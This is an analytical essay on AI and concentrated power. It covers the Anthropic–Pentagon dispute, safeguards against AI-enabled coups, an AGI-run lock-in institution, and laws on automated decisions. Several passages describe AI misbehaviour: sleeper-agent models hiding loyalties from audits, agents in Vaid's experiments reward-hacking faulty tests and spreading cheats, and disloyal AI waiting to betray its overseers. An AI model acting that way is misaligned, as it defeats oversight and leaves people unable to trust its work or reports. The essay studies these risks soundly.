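The two courts disagree about the government's motive, but their rulings conflict less than the headlines suggested. The law in the Washington case covers more people, so it is easier to apply to an American company with no hostile intent. The courts' factual findings can also both be true, because a company can train a model to refuse something and be unable to change the model afterwards.

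The evidence that Claude refuses tasks also needs context. When Claude turned down some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2025, the CDC was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about the use of Claude in the military operation, but Amodei confirmed that the company had no objection.

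The California ruling did not lift the designation in the Washington case. In early September a senior Pentagon official said that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear its case. It argued that the court's ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to the petition as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed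 rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Whether a supplier should have a veto

The government's best argument is that voters can remove a president and Congress can cut a military budget, but neither can dismiss the head of a private company. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backed the government in court, says in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that commanders face uncertainty if an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception. If so, a commander might have had to wait for a company's permission during an attack.

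Amodei accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he offered to help the department move to another supplier. In court, Anthropic argued that the government may stop buying from a company that refuses its terms but may not punish the company for refusing. In its rehearing petition, Anthropic warned that US companies now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

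"Veto" also overstates the power that the two restrictions gave Anthropic. They existed only in a contract, and the company's only real power was to refuse to sign it, because it would have had no way to see or stop a violation by the military.

Restrictions that a company trains into a model, by contrast, work without anyone watching. But they also concentrate the power to refuse. Thousands of human soldiers can each decide whether to obey an order, whereas if an army relies on copies of one model, a few people at the company that trained it decide in advance for every copy. This is a good reason not to let companies set the limits, even for someone who likes the ones Anthropic chose. It doesn't justify leaving them to the president or the defence secretary, who give the orders that soldiers might need to refuse. Congress could set the limits by law, and neither ruling prevents that.

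### AI that follows the law

One safeguard Forethought proposes against AI-enabled coups is for developers to train AI to obey the law and refuse to help anyone seize power. This could restore some of the protection that human refusal provides. It might be more reliable, because a leader can replace a general who refuses an order, whereas every copy of a model would refuse the same order. But the copies would also share the same mistakes, and a leader who managed to change the training would change how all of them behave.

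This safeguard is compatible, at least on paper, with the military's "all lawful uses" term, since a model that refused only illegal orders would still allow every lawful use. But it is hard to decide whether an order is lawful when it arrives. Robodebt was unlawful from the start, but Australian officials treated it as lawful for more than four years. An AI that accepted its department's view of the law would have sent every debt notice. If it judged the law for itself, it would sometimes refuse a lawful order by mistake, and the D.C. Circuit accepted that kind of uncertainty as a reason for the government to exclude Claude.

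AI that follows the law also protects people only as well as the law does. In China, such a system would help the police identify protesters. In the United States, it would carry out any mass surveillance that Congress had failed to forbid, which was Anthropic's concern. Forethought designed its safeguards for democracies, and requiring AI to follow the law relies on the legislature keeping those laws up to date.

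### Several suppliers

Forethought also wants armies to buy AI from several companies, so that no single company can build a secret loyalty into all of an army's AI. How much this helps depends on how large a share of the army a plotter needs. Suppose each supplier has an independent 10% chance of being secretly disloyal. An army with one supplier faces a 10% risk. If three suppliers each provide a third of its robots and a coup needs the robots from all three, the risk falls to 0.1%. If a coup needs the robots from only two, the risk is 2.8%.

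But if any one third of the robots is enough for a coup, the risk rises to 27%. Forethought notes that past coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. So buying from several suppliers is only safer if the loyal robots can and do fight back. The suppliers also have to be independent, which they would not be if they all built on the same model.

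The Pentagon dispute showed another drawback of using several suppliers. Hegseth could do without Anthropic because other companies were willing to accept his terms. Like the foreign workers in the Gulf, AI companies have little power to refuse when each is easy to replace. Using several suppliers protects a country against a disloyal company, but it also makes it easier for the government to get round a company that objects.

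### Audits for hidden loyalties

Researchers have built experimental "sleeper agents", AI systems that hide their real goals until they can act on them. The military and its cloud providers test each new Claude model by giving it realistic tasks and comparing its answers with those of people and earlier models. This can catch a model that generally behaves badly, but it may miss a sleeper agent, whose hidden loyalty might appear only in a situation that no tester thought of. Forethought therefore recommends that auditors also examine the model itself, its training data and the code that trained it.

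The government also feared "hidden biases or backdoors" in Claude, but in the California case it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. If so, models from the companies that accepted the Pentagon's terms need audits just as much. Auditors who report only to the president might find that a model was secretly loyal to its company's chief executive, but they would have little reason to object to a model loyal to the president.

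### Limits on what one person commands

The last of these safeguards is a rule that no single person may direct enough military AI to stage a coup. It is the most direct answer to the problem, because it would work even if the AI obeyed every order. But it is difficult to combine with the way armies work, because the US president commands the entire military. The number of people who have to pass on the president's orders limits that power day to day. An army of machines would need a substitute for that limit, such as separate officers who each control some of the robots, or a second approval for any use of them inside the country.

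Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards it proposes, but argues that some are hard for one person to undo, including government oversight and terms of use enforced by the technology. Anthropic's terms were not of that kind, and the administration got around them within days by dropping Anthropic as a supplier. Leaders are also likely to buy AI before they consider how to limit its use. In China, police forces bought most of their extra AI within three months of the unrest.

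Every extra approval takes time, and an army that expects to fight another army of machines will want as few approvals as possible. The officers who give the approvals also need protection from dismissal. Otherwise a leader could find someone else to give the order, as the Chinese army did with General Xu.

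## A design for an institution run entirely by AGI

A ruler with an army of loyal machines would still grow old and die, and the successor might want something different. In *AGI and Lock-in* (Forethought, 2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman describe an institution that avoids this problem. In it, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, would do all five of the jobs that people did in the Trelleborg benefits office. The paper argues that such an institution could pursue its founders' goal for millions of years, and perhaps for trillions.

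Finnveden and colleagues claim only that such an institution is feasible. They say little about whether anyone would want to build it, and they accept that it might not be possible as soon as AGI exists. They imagine that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agree to set it up and give it the means to defend itself. They are most confident that it could last for millions of years on Earth, because an institution could do so even if it never changed. Leaving aside alien civilisations, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years.

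### What lock-in means

Finnveden and colleagues say that a feature of the future becomes locked in at a particular time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then, and only a much smaller set of outcomes has any real chance afterwards. Human extinction is one example. They worry most about global value lock-in, after which everyone powerful holds values from a narrow range and is very unlikely to adopt any from outside it.

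The philosopher Toby Ord defined lock-in as a state that is almost impossible to change, but this depends on who is supposed to be able to make the change. An AI that enforces a constitution might be able to rewrite it but never want to. The newer definition covers that case, but its authors admit that it doesn't distinguish a society that rushed into its values from one that thought about them for centuries and remains open to argument but is unlikely to change its mind.

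### How the design works

The founders begin by recording what they want, which could be almost anything, such as banning certain weapons, honouring a religion or making sure that future decisions are democratic. Written rules leave gaps, and nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a technology invented long after they died. The founders could instead discuss difficult cases with an AI at length, then store it so that it can answer questions later.

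Computers can preserve this record almost perfectly. If the institution stores several copies of each piece of data and trusts the majority, the chance that random damage corrupts most of them falls exponentially with the number of copies. A fire could still destroy every copy in one building, so the institution also spreads copies around the world and replaces any it loses.

This error correction protects the stored goal but not the AI systems that act on it. Those systems have to learn about the world, and learning could gradually change their goals, a process called value drift. People's values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, and if an AGI's values are too, nobody can be sure that new experience won't change its goals. Goals also depend on concepts, so an AI told to preserve democracy might act differently once its idea of democracy had changed.

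The institution's main defence against drift is to start a fresh copy of the stored AI whenever it faces a new situation or a high-stakes decision. The copy has had no time to drift, and the institution tells it only what it needs to know. Since the order of the facts might affect the answer, the institution can brief several copies differently and have them discuss the decision. It often resets AI systems that do routine work to a state it has tested. Systems that need long experience have supervisors that are less exposed to the work and can block anything catastrophic. Majority votes among many copies remove drift that is effectively random.

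Some arguments might keep changing the copies' minds. A cautious institution could respond by choosing a safe but mediocre option and keeping its AI systems away from such arguments. In the extreme case, it could stop all progress in philosophy and technology.

The institution also has to be stronger than any rival. With enough loyal AI systems, it could watch everyone else as closely as necessary. Finnveden and colleagues think it might only need to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or leaving to settle space.

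The philosopher William MacAskill gives a more concrete example in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), in which the world's dominant power trains an AGI to understand and enforce a constitution, and makes all police and military AI obey it. The dominant power stores copies of the AGI in several places and reloads the original to check that later versions have not drifted. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the US Constitution means. Unlike Tornado Cash's permanent contracts, which could only follow fixed rules, this AGI could apply its constitution to cases nobody had foreseen.

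A country could also do this within its own borders without dominating the world. Two countries could have AGI enforce a treaty between them, if each could verify that the other's military AI would obey it. In all these versions, people are essential only for setting up the institution. After that, they can intervene only in ways the founders chose to allow.

### What has ended institutions before

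Past states have ended or changed course for reasons that AGI might remove. Finnveden and colleagues discuss four.

| Cause | Example | What would have to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Invasion | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years | Dominance over every other state |
| Death of leaders | The Soviet Union and China changed course under new leaders | Leaders or AI systems that do not age |
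| New technology | The printing press helped Protestantism to spread | A lead too large for any invention to overturn, or an end to major inventions |
| Rebellion | Soldiers join a coup or let it happen | Loyal AI in the jobs of soldiers and officials |

AGI that stayed loyal would deal directly with the death of leaders and with coups by a regime's own supporters. MacAskill imagines Stalin filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. But ageing may matter less than this example suggests. The economist Bryan Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. However, an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg indicates that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer, evidently because most lose power in other ways first.

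Invasion, new technology and popular revolt are harder to rule out, because the institution would have to be far stronger than everyone else. AGI does not guarantee that, since several countries could have it at once and would then threaten one another much as states do now. MacAskill suggests that even without a single dominant power, several countries could each keep their own institutions indefinitely if technology made defence much easier than attack. Past advantages for defenders, such as castles and trenches, were temporary.

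### How long institutions last now

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, tracked 426 US federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997. By 1997, 251 of them (59%) had ended, a rate of about 3.8% a year. An earlier study, which suggested that agencies almost never end, left out those that were both created and ended between its two dates, 1923 and 1973. Politics was one of the main causes of termination. An agency's risk rose by about two-thirds when the president was from a different party than the president who was in office when the agency was created.

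Carpenter and Lewis's *Political Learning from Rare Events* explains that agencies do not simply become safer from abolition with age, because politicians need time to learn about an agency before they decide to end it. An agency's purpose can survive its abolition. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, a new board took over its remaining functions, and Lewis notes that such transfers are usual.

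National constitutions last about as long as agencies. In data going back to 1789, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, found that half were dead by the age of 18 and only 19% reached 50. Coups roughly doubled the risk of replacement, and defeat in war raised it by about half. The yearly risk peaks at about 2.7% around the age of 15 and is still about 2% at 50, according to Elkins (2009), in *Are Constitutions like Marriage?*

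Elkins and colleagues estimate that 70% of constitutions that are easy to amend reach the age of 50, compared with 13% of those that are hard to amend. Ginsburg and Melton credit flexibility for the survival of Norway's constitution, which was 200 years old in 2014, according to The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014). Only 14 of the 900 constitutions they counted had reached 100, although many of the others had been adopted less than a century earlier.

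This pattern suggests a weakness in a design meant to keep a goal fixed. Norway's constitution lasted partly because Norwegians could amend it. An AGI that interprets its goal in new situations has some of the same flexibility, but it cannot drop a goal that circumstances have made bad.

### What a million years would require

An institution with a constant yearly risk of failure *q* has an even chance of lasting a million years if (1 − *q*)^1,000,000 = 0.5. That makes *q* about 1 in 1.4 million, which is about 29,000 times lower than the yearly risk for a 50-year-old constitution.

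| Yearly risk of failure | Time with an even chance of survival | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.8% (US agencies) | 18 years | Almost none |
| 2% (constitutions aged 50) | 34 years | Almost none |
| 1 in 1,000 | 690 years | 37% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 69,000 years | 99% |
| 1 in 1.4 million | 1 million years | 99.9% |

The survival rates come from institutions that people run, so they don't show how long an AGI institution would last, but they give an idea of how much AGI would have to improve on people.

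Natural disasters alone could be too great a risk. Ord estimates that they have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of causing human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. At that rate, humanity would have a 37% chance of avoiding both for a million years. Even if nobody ever attacked it, an AGI institution would therefore need to be tougher than humanity to have a 50% chance of surviving that long. Finnveden and colleagues argue that it would be, because machines don't catch biological diseases and the main global danger from asteroids and supervolcanoes is dust that blocks sunlight for years. An institution with nuclear power or enough stored energy could wait for the dust to clear.

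The risk would not have to be so low at first. MacAskill describes a government that is very likely to stay in power for 10 years and uses that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The point of no return could therefore come long before anyone had the technology for permanent control.

Seventeen such periods, each twice as long as the one before, add up to about 1.3 million years. If the government has a 5% chance of losing power in each, its chance of surviving all 17 is 42%. But keeping the risk at 5% per period means roughly halving the yearly risk from one period to the next. The yearly risk for constitutions falls much more slowly, by only about a quarter between the ages of 15 and 50. A government with AGI might do better, but it would have to keep finding ways to reduce that risk.

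MacAskill thinks it fairly likely that events in our lifetimes will have extremely persistent effects on the future, because people in power have often tried to entrench themselves and AGI would give them better tools for doing so. History supports the first reason well, but the second depends on whether those tools would work.

### Whether copies make independent mistakes

Suppose that five copies of an AI vote on each decision, and each errs independently 1% of the time. The majority is wrong when three or more err together, which has a probability of

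10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² + 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99 + 0.01⁵ ≈ 0.00001

The vote therefore goes wrong about once in 100,000 decisions, which makes it about a thousand times as reliable as a single copy.

If the copies also share a fault that makes them all choose wrongly once in 1,000 decisions, the vote fails about once in 990 decisions, which is still about a tenth as often as one copy. Adding more voters hardly helps. With nine copies, independent errors would make the vote fail only about once in 80 million decisions, but the shared fault would still make it fail once in 1,000.

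If the institution made one decision a year where a mistake would be fatal, five independent copies would give it an even chance of lasting about 70,000 years. The shared fault would reduce this to about 700 years. In practice, an institution could survive many mistakes by noticing and correcting them, but copies that share a fault are also likely to miss the same mistakes.

Today's AI models do share faults. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences related to each other, for example whether one contradicted the other. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The effective number of independent votes is

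*k*/[1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*]

where *k* is the number of models and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.39, this gives about 2.2 votes. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of models would count for no more than about 2.6. Some of these errors may be differences of opinion, because the right answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen.

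*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result for legal questions with fixed answers. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

Using models from different developers may not solve this. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) used models' internal activity to measure how often two models accept the same false claim. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading the models' activity, shared acceptance rose slightly.

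Copies of a single AI probably have even more in common than these models do. Finnveden and colleagues account for this by proposing using votes only to guard against random drift. Their estimate of how stable the institution could be therefore depends on finding the faults that all the copies share.

### When one agent cheats

AI agents can also influence one another, so copies that start out making separate mistakes may not stay independent. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents wrote code for problems that each had a faulty test, which correct code would fail. They were instructed to report any task they could not complete and not to write code just to satisfy particular tests. An agent cheated if it wrote code to return the wrong answer needed to pass the faulty test.

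In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. Agents then worked in teams with a shared record of what their teammates had submitted. After seeing a teammate's cheat that an automatic check had accepted, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work.

A vote makes a group more reliable only if most of its members would usually be right, and otherwise it can make things worse. If five agents each cheat independently 7% of the time, a majority cheats in about 0.3% of cases. If each has seen an accepted cheat and cheats 94% of the time, a majority cheats in 99.8% of cases.

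Catching the cheat did not always stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated anyway. Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record did not show whether the cheat had been accepted, compared with 82% when it showed that the cheat had been accepted.

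Two of Vaid's results are more encouraging for the AGI design. First, starting again with a fresh copy removed most of the bad influence of seeing an accepted cheat, though it did not make the agents honest. When agents continued in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on their next problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Second, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, so some models can resist this influence.

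The experiments used only programming tasks, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. The agents' underlying models did not change, so their behaviour changed but their values may not have. Still, the results show a conflict within the AGI design. Fresh copies are useful because nothing has influenced them, yet Finnveden and colleagues also want the copies to discuss difficult decisions. It would be safer for each copy to record its vote before it sees what the others think.

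### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection is that nobody knows how to align AGI reliably with any goal, let alone keep it aligned for a million years. Finnveden and colleagues reply that a dominant institution needs to solve only an easier version of the problem. Its AI needs to be only about as capable as people. The AI can be slow and expensive, because the institution can stop anyone from using a faster, less trustworthy kind. The AI's values need only be close to those of the institution's founders, who might prefer one imperfect handover to AI over many imperfect handovers between human generations.

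The institution could test its AI systems, but a disloyal one might wait to betray it until a situation arose that was too long or complicated to simulate. Finnveden and colleagues propose close supervision in such situations, and better tools for reading an AI's thoughts. They add that if researchers never solve alignment, misaligned AI will probably end up in charge, so human institutions would not continue as before. That may be true, but it isn't evidence that their design would work.

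An institution of AI systems also needs electricity, chips, buildings and spare parts. If people supply any of these, they can bring it down by refusing to. The reply is that AGI can by definition do every task a person can, including mining, manufacturing and repairs. But this means that AI that can do only office work would not be enough. The AI-run shops still needed people to restock the shelves. Until machines can do all the physical work, including making and repairing other machines, the institution is not self-perpetuating and some people can still stop it by refusing to work.

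A rival could also threaten the institution by inventing something better, especially if the institution avoids new ideas to protect its values. The design therefore assumes that the institution is already dominant and can stop rivals from growing. Finnveden and colleagues consider the cost of assigning an AI to watch each person all the time. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent computing power that was probably at least equal to a human brain's. At that price, watching 8 billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the output of the world economy.

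The price of computing has fallen at least sixfold per decade. If that continued, the cost would be about $20 trillion a year after two decades, and AGI might also make the world much richer. The institution might also need less surveillance than this estimate assumes. Finnveden and colleagues think that getting the world's powers to agree would be a much bigger obstacle than the cost. That seems right, because rivals could block the institution before it became dominant enough to overcome them.

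Finally, the institution might decay from within. Biological diseases evolve through copying errors, and Finnveden and colleagues argue that digital error correction would prevent almost all such errors in AI. They expect supervisors to notice any harmful pattern that spreads in another way. The cheating in Vaid's experiments spread without copying errors, through records that the agents read as part of their work, and it kept spreading after a reviewer rejected it. The institution could isolate its agents more, but they would then learn less from one another. It could also stop changing altogether. It could still last millions of years on Earth that way, but it might be unprepared for a problem its founders had not imagined.

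### Protecting the ability to change

Stability could also protect people's freedom to change their minds. Finnveden and colleagues suggest an institution that only a few approved processes could change, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. Such an institution could prevent coups while letting the population vote for different laws. It might also be the only way to make sure nobody ever locks in something worse.

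The founders of such an institution would have to decide whether voters could abolish the AGI that protects their votes. If voters could abolish it, one majority might do so and then end elections. If voters could not abolish it, people would have permanently lost control over the most powerful part of their government. Requiring several votes over many years would make a hasty decision less likely, but the AGI would still have to judge whether each vote was fair, and people could not overrule it if its idea of fairness drifted.

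Votes also offer little protection if those in power can decide what voters want. MacAskill expects that most future beings will probably be AI systems whose preferences somebody has designed, and that parents may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. A regime could then win every election without cheating. To keep change possible, the founders would need to guarantee the right to vote and also limit who may create new voters.

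## Laws that reserve decisions to people

The founders of an AGI institution could choose which decisions to leave to people. Governments already make this choice on a smaller scale when they let software decide cases. Suppose a café owner, trading under her own name, asks her city for a permit to put tables on the pavement. The city's software predicts too many noise complaints and rejects her application before any official has looked at it. What she can do about the rejection depends on the law where she lives.

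### One refused permit under four sets of rules

In 2018 French senators challenged a law that let public bodies decide individual cases by algorithm alone. They argued that a self-learning algorithm could revise its own rules, so nobody would know which rules had produced a decision. France's constitutional court, the Conseil constitutionnel (2018), upheld the law in decision 2018-765 DC, but only because of the conditions attached to it.

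The city would have to tell the café owner that an algorithm had made the decision and, if she asked, explain the algorithm's main features. She could appeal to the city, which could not rely on the algorithm alone to answer her. The algorithm could not use sensitive data, such as information about her health or political opinions. If explaining how the algorithm worked would reveal certain official secrets, the city could not let it decide alone.

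The court also required public bodies to control an algorithm and its changes well enough to explain in detail how it handled a person's case. They therefore cannot base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without their control and validation. If the city's software retrained itself and began refusing every corner café, those refusals would be unlawful unless the city had approved the change.

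The decision doesn't specify what validation involves, so officials might approve thousands of small changes every morning without understanding them. AI agents are also hard to fit into this scheme, because the court assumed that a public body defines the rules and criteria in advance. An agent can treat an unusual café in a way nobody planned, even if the model it runs on never changes.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that the person explicitly consents to, or that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. The city would probably need a law of the last kind, such as the French one. If a company owned the café, Article 22 might not help, because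 the GDPR protects only people.

The city might try to avoid Article 22 by having an official sign each refusal, but the EU's Court of Justice made this harder in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a bank a score for a customer, and the bank refused her a loan. The court held that producing such a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a noise score that officials nearly always follow could count as the decision, even if an official signs each refusal. The court did not say how often officials must follow a score for this to apply.

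The European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 in November 2025. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that this would move away from a general ban on fully automated decisions. The first draft from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, appeared to drop the change to the article's structure, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). A later draft (Council of the EU, 2026) would still let a company automate a decision about a contract even if a person could have made it. The Council agreed its position in October 2026, but the European Parliament is not due to settle its own until February 2027, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). The contract rule would not affect the café owner, because a permit isn't a contract.

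Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. Those people must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. For most systems, the article does not require a person to approve each decision, so software could still refuse a permit by itself.

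Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses that includes public benefits, hiring and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Systems already in use are exempt as long as their design doesn't change significantly, although the original Act set a final deadline of August 2030 for those meant for public authorities.

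Even then, Article 14 may not help the café owner. The new regulation's preamble lists tools that score permit applications as an example of "other AI systems", separate from high-risk ones. The Act also excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so it would probably not have covered MiDAS or Robodebt.

The United Kingdom, which kept the GDPR when it left the EU, has loosened its version. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations can automate most significant decisions that don't use sensitive data. They must tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and ask for a human to intervene. The main provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026.

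| Rule | Can software refuse the permit alone? | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| French decision of 2018 | Yes, if the city controls the software's rules | A person must consider any appeal |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Only if a law authorises it | Whatever safeguards that law contains |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Yes | A person able to override the system, if it is high-risk |
| UK Act of 2025 | Yes, unless it uses sensitive data | A person intervenes if she asks |

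For this applicant, the French and British rules are more alike than their reputations suggest. Both let software refuse her and then let her appeal to a person. The main difference is that the French city must also keep control of how the software's rules change, which protects applicants who never appeal.

### Whether reviewers change anything

All four rules rely on a person being able to spot a bad decision. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveyed 41 such policies. Some restricted fully automated decisions, while others required officials to keep their discretion or to contribute something "meaningful". Green concluded that people are mostly unable to do what these policies require.

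Experiments on automation bias support Green's conclusion. In 1999 Linda Skitka and colleagues had students carry out a simulated flying task, some with an automated aid that occasionally failed to report an event. Students with the aid responded to 59% of these events, compared with 97% for students without it, even though the events were visible on the other instruments.

Experts can also be misled by wrong suggestions from an AI. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms for signs of cancer, and gave them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the right rating 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong, compared with 82% and 46% for the most experienced. Experience helped a lot when the suggestion was wrong, but even the most experienced radiologists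 did not reliably catch the errors.

Software may not be the cause of this deference, though. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three studies in the Netherlands, with 605 people, 904 people and 1,345 civil servants. Participants made a hypothetical decision with advice from either an algorithm or a human expert, and they were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. In the second study, people followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype. The civil servants in the third did not, perhaps because the study took place soon after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of benefit fraud.

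Poland used software to sort unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to figures obtained by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish rights group. The software may have been nearly always right, though clerks also had little time and some feared their supervisors' reaction.

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer calls about suspected child neglect see a risk score for each family. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) studied a period when a technical fault made some scores wrong. The staff did not know about the fault, but they overruled the software more often when its score was wrong. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022) found that following the software in every case would have produced a gap of about 20 percentage points between the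 shares of Black and white children investigated. With staff making the decisions, the gap was 9 points.

The Allegheny staff had heard the call, so they had information the software lacked, and they were free to disagree. An official who can visit the café's street is in a similar position, but one who sees only a noise score has little reason to reject it.

Reviewers also make mistakes. Suppose the software refuses 1,000 permits, 50 of them wrongly, and a reviewer catches 46% of the wrong refusals, or 23. If the reviewer also reverses 3% of the 950 correct refusals, the city grants about 29 permits it should have refused and ends up with more errors than before. The city might still prefer this result, since removing a few tables later is easier than compensating a business that failed.

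### Who gets the blame

Green also objects that a review requirement makes faulty software look acceptable. Because a person will review its decisions, a city can buy a system it would not otherwise trust, even though nobody has tested whether the reviews work. An official who has to sign 200 refusals in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each. If a refusal turns out to be wrong, the city can blame the official.

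Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, this person absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Many organisations would respond by disciplining or retraining the official, which would leave the software and the workload unchanged.

There is still a good case for human review. A person can hear facts that the application form has no box for, and can object to a rule that the software applies perfectly. Experiments that score reviewers on accuracy don't measure the ability to object to a rule, because they take the correct answer as given. The café owner may also want someone to give her a reason and take responsibility for it, even if that person is no more accurate than the software.

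Green would require the agency to show that the software suits the task and that the planned oversight works, and then submit its case for public approval. This is better than requiring a signature because the agency can fail to prove its case. For example, the city could slip applications with known errors into the reviewers' queue and publish how many errors they catch. An outside auditor should choose the errors, since the city has an interest in a good result.

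In July 2026 the EU softened its general duty on organisations to make sure their staff understand AI. Organisations must now support such learning but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The AI Act still requires the people who oversee high-risk systems to be competent, but that duty is among those postponed to 2027.

### Rules for the institution

Reviewing individual cases well can still leave the institution unchanged. The café owner might win her permit while the software keeps refusing everyone else, as happened with Robodebt's debts. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) argue that individual rights do little about the way AI concentrates power, and that controls often arrive after design choices that are hard to undo. They want the law to treat some AI systems as actors in society alongside people, states and companies. Their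 criticism of individual rights holds even without that legal change, because lawmakers can also put duties on the organisation that uses the software.

The most forceful of these is a sunset law, which ends an agency or a legal power on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. Supporters of an institution then have to win a vote to keep it, whereas it would normally continue until opponents won a vote to end it.

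Renewal is usual but not automatic. Texas has reviewed its agencies under a sunset law since 1977 and has abolished around 40 outright and merged or transferred the work of about 50 more, but it has kept most of those it reviewed, often with changes. Many other US states adopted similar laws in the late 1970s, and several later repealed or suspended them because the reviews took a lot of work and closed few agencies.

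An expiry date in a law seems to matter most when organised opponents are ready to use it. In 2001 the US Congress set 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005. It then made 14 permanent and renewed the other two for a few years at a time. In 2015, after Edward Snowden's leaks, opponents used one of these expiry dates to end the bulk collection of Americans' phone records, and in March 2020 Congress let those two provisions lapse. It had also let a ban on certain assault weapons expire in 2004.

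If a council has a 90% chance of renewing its permit software every five years, the software has a 35% chance of lasting 50 years. If the chance of each renewal is 99%, the software has a 90% chance of lasting that long. The chance of renewal will be close to 99% if nobody in the city can still process permits by hand. The council may also renew too readily if its only evidence is a report the software produced. An expiry date therefore needs an independent review and a workable fallback.

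Public registers help outsiders find out what to challenge, but only if agencies fill them in. The British government made its register of algorithms compulsory for central departments in February 2024, but that November the Guardian reported that no department had registered an AI system since the requirement began. More entries followed within weeks. The EU amendment still requires providers to register AI that has a listed sensitive use but that they consider low-risk, though in less detail. For the café owner, the most useful entry would be how many permits the software refused and how many of those refusals the city reversed on appeal, because a journalist could use those figures without understanding the code.

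An appeal could also correct more than one decision. If only one in 20 wrongly refused applicants appeals, a city that corrects only successful appeals leaves at least 95% of its wrongful refusals in place. A law could require the city, after a successful appeal, to look for everyone else it refused for the same reason, and to suspend the part of the software responsible until the search is finished.

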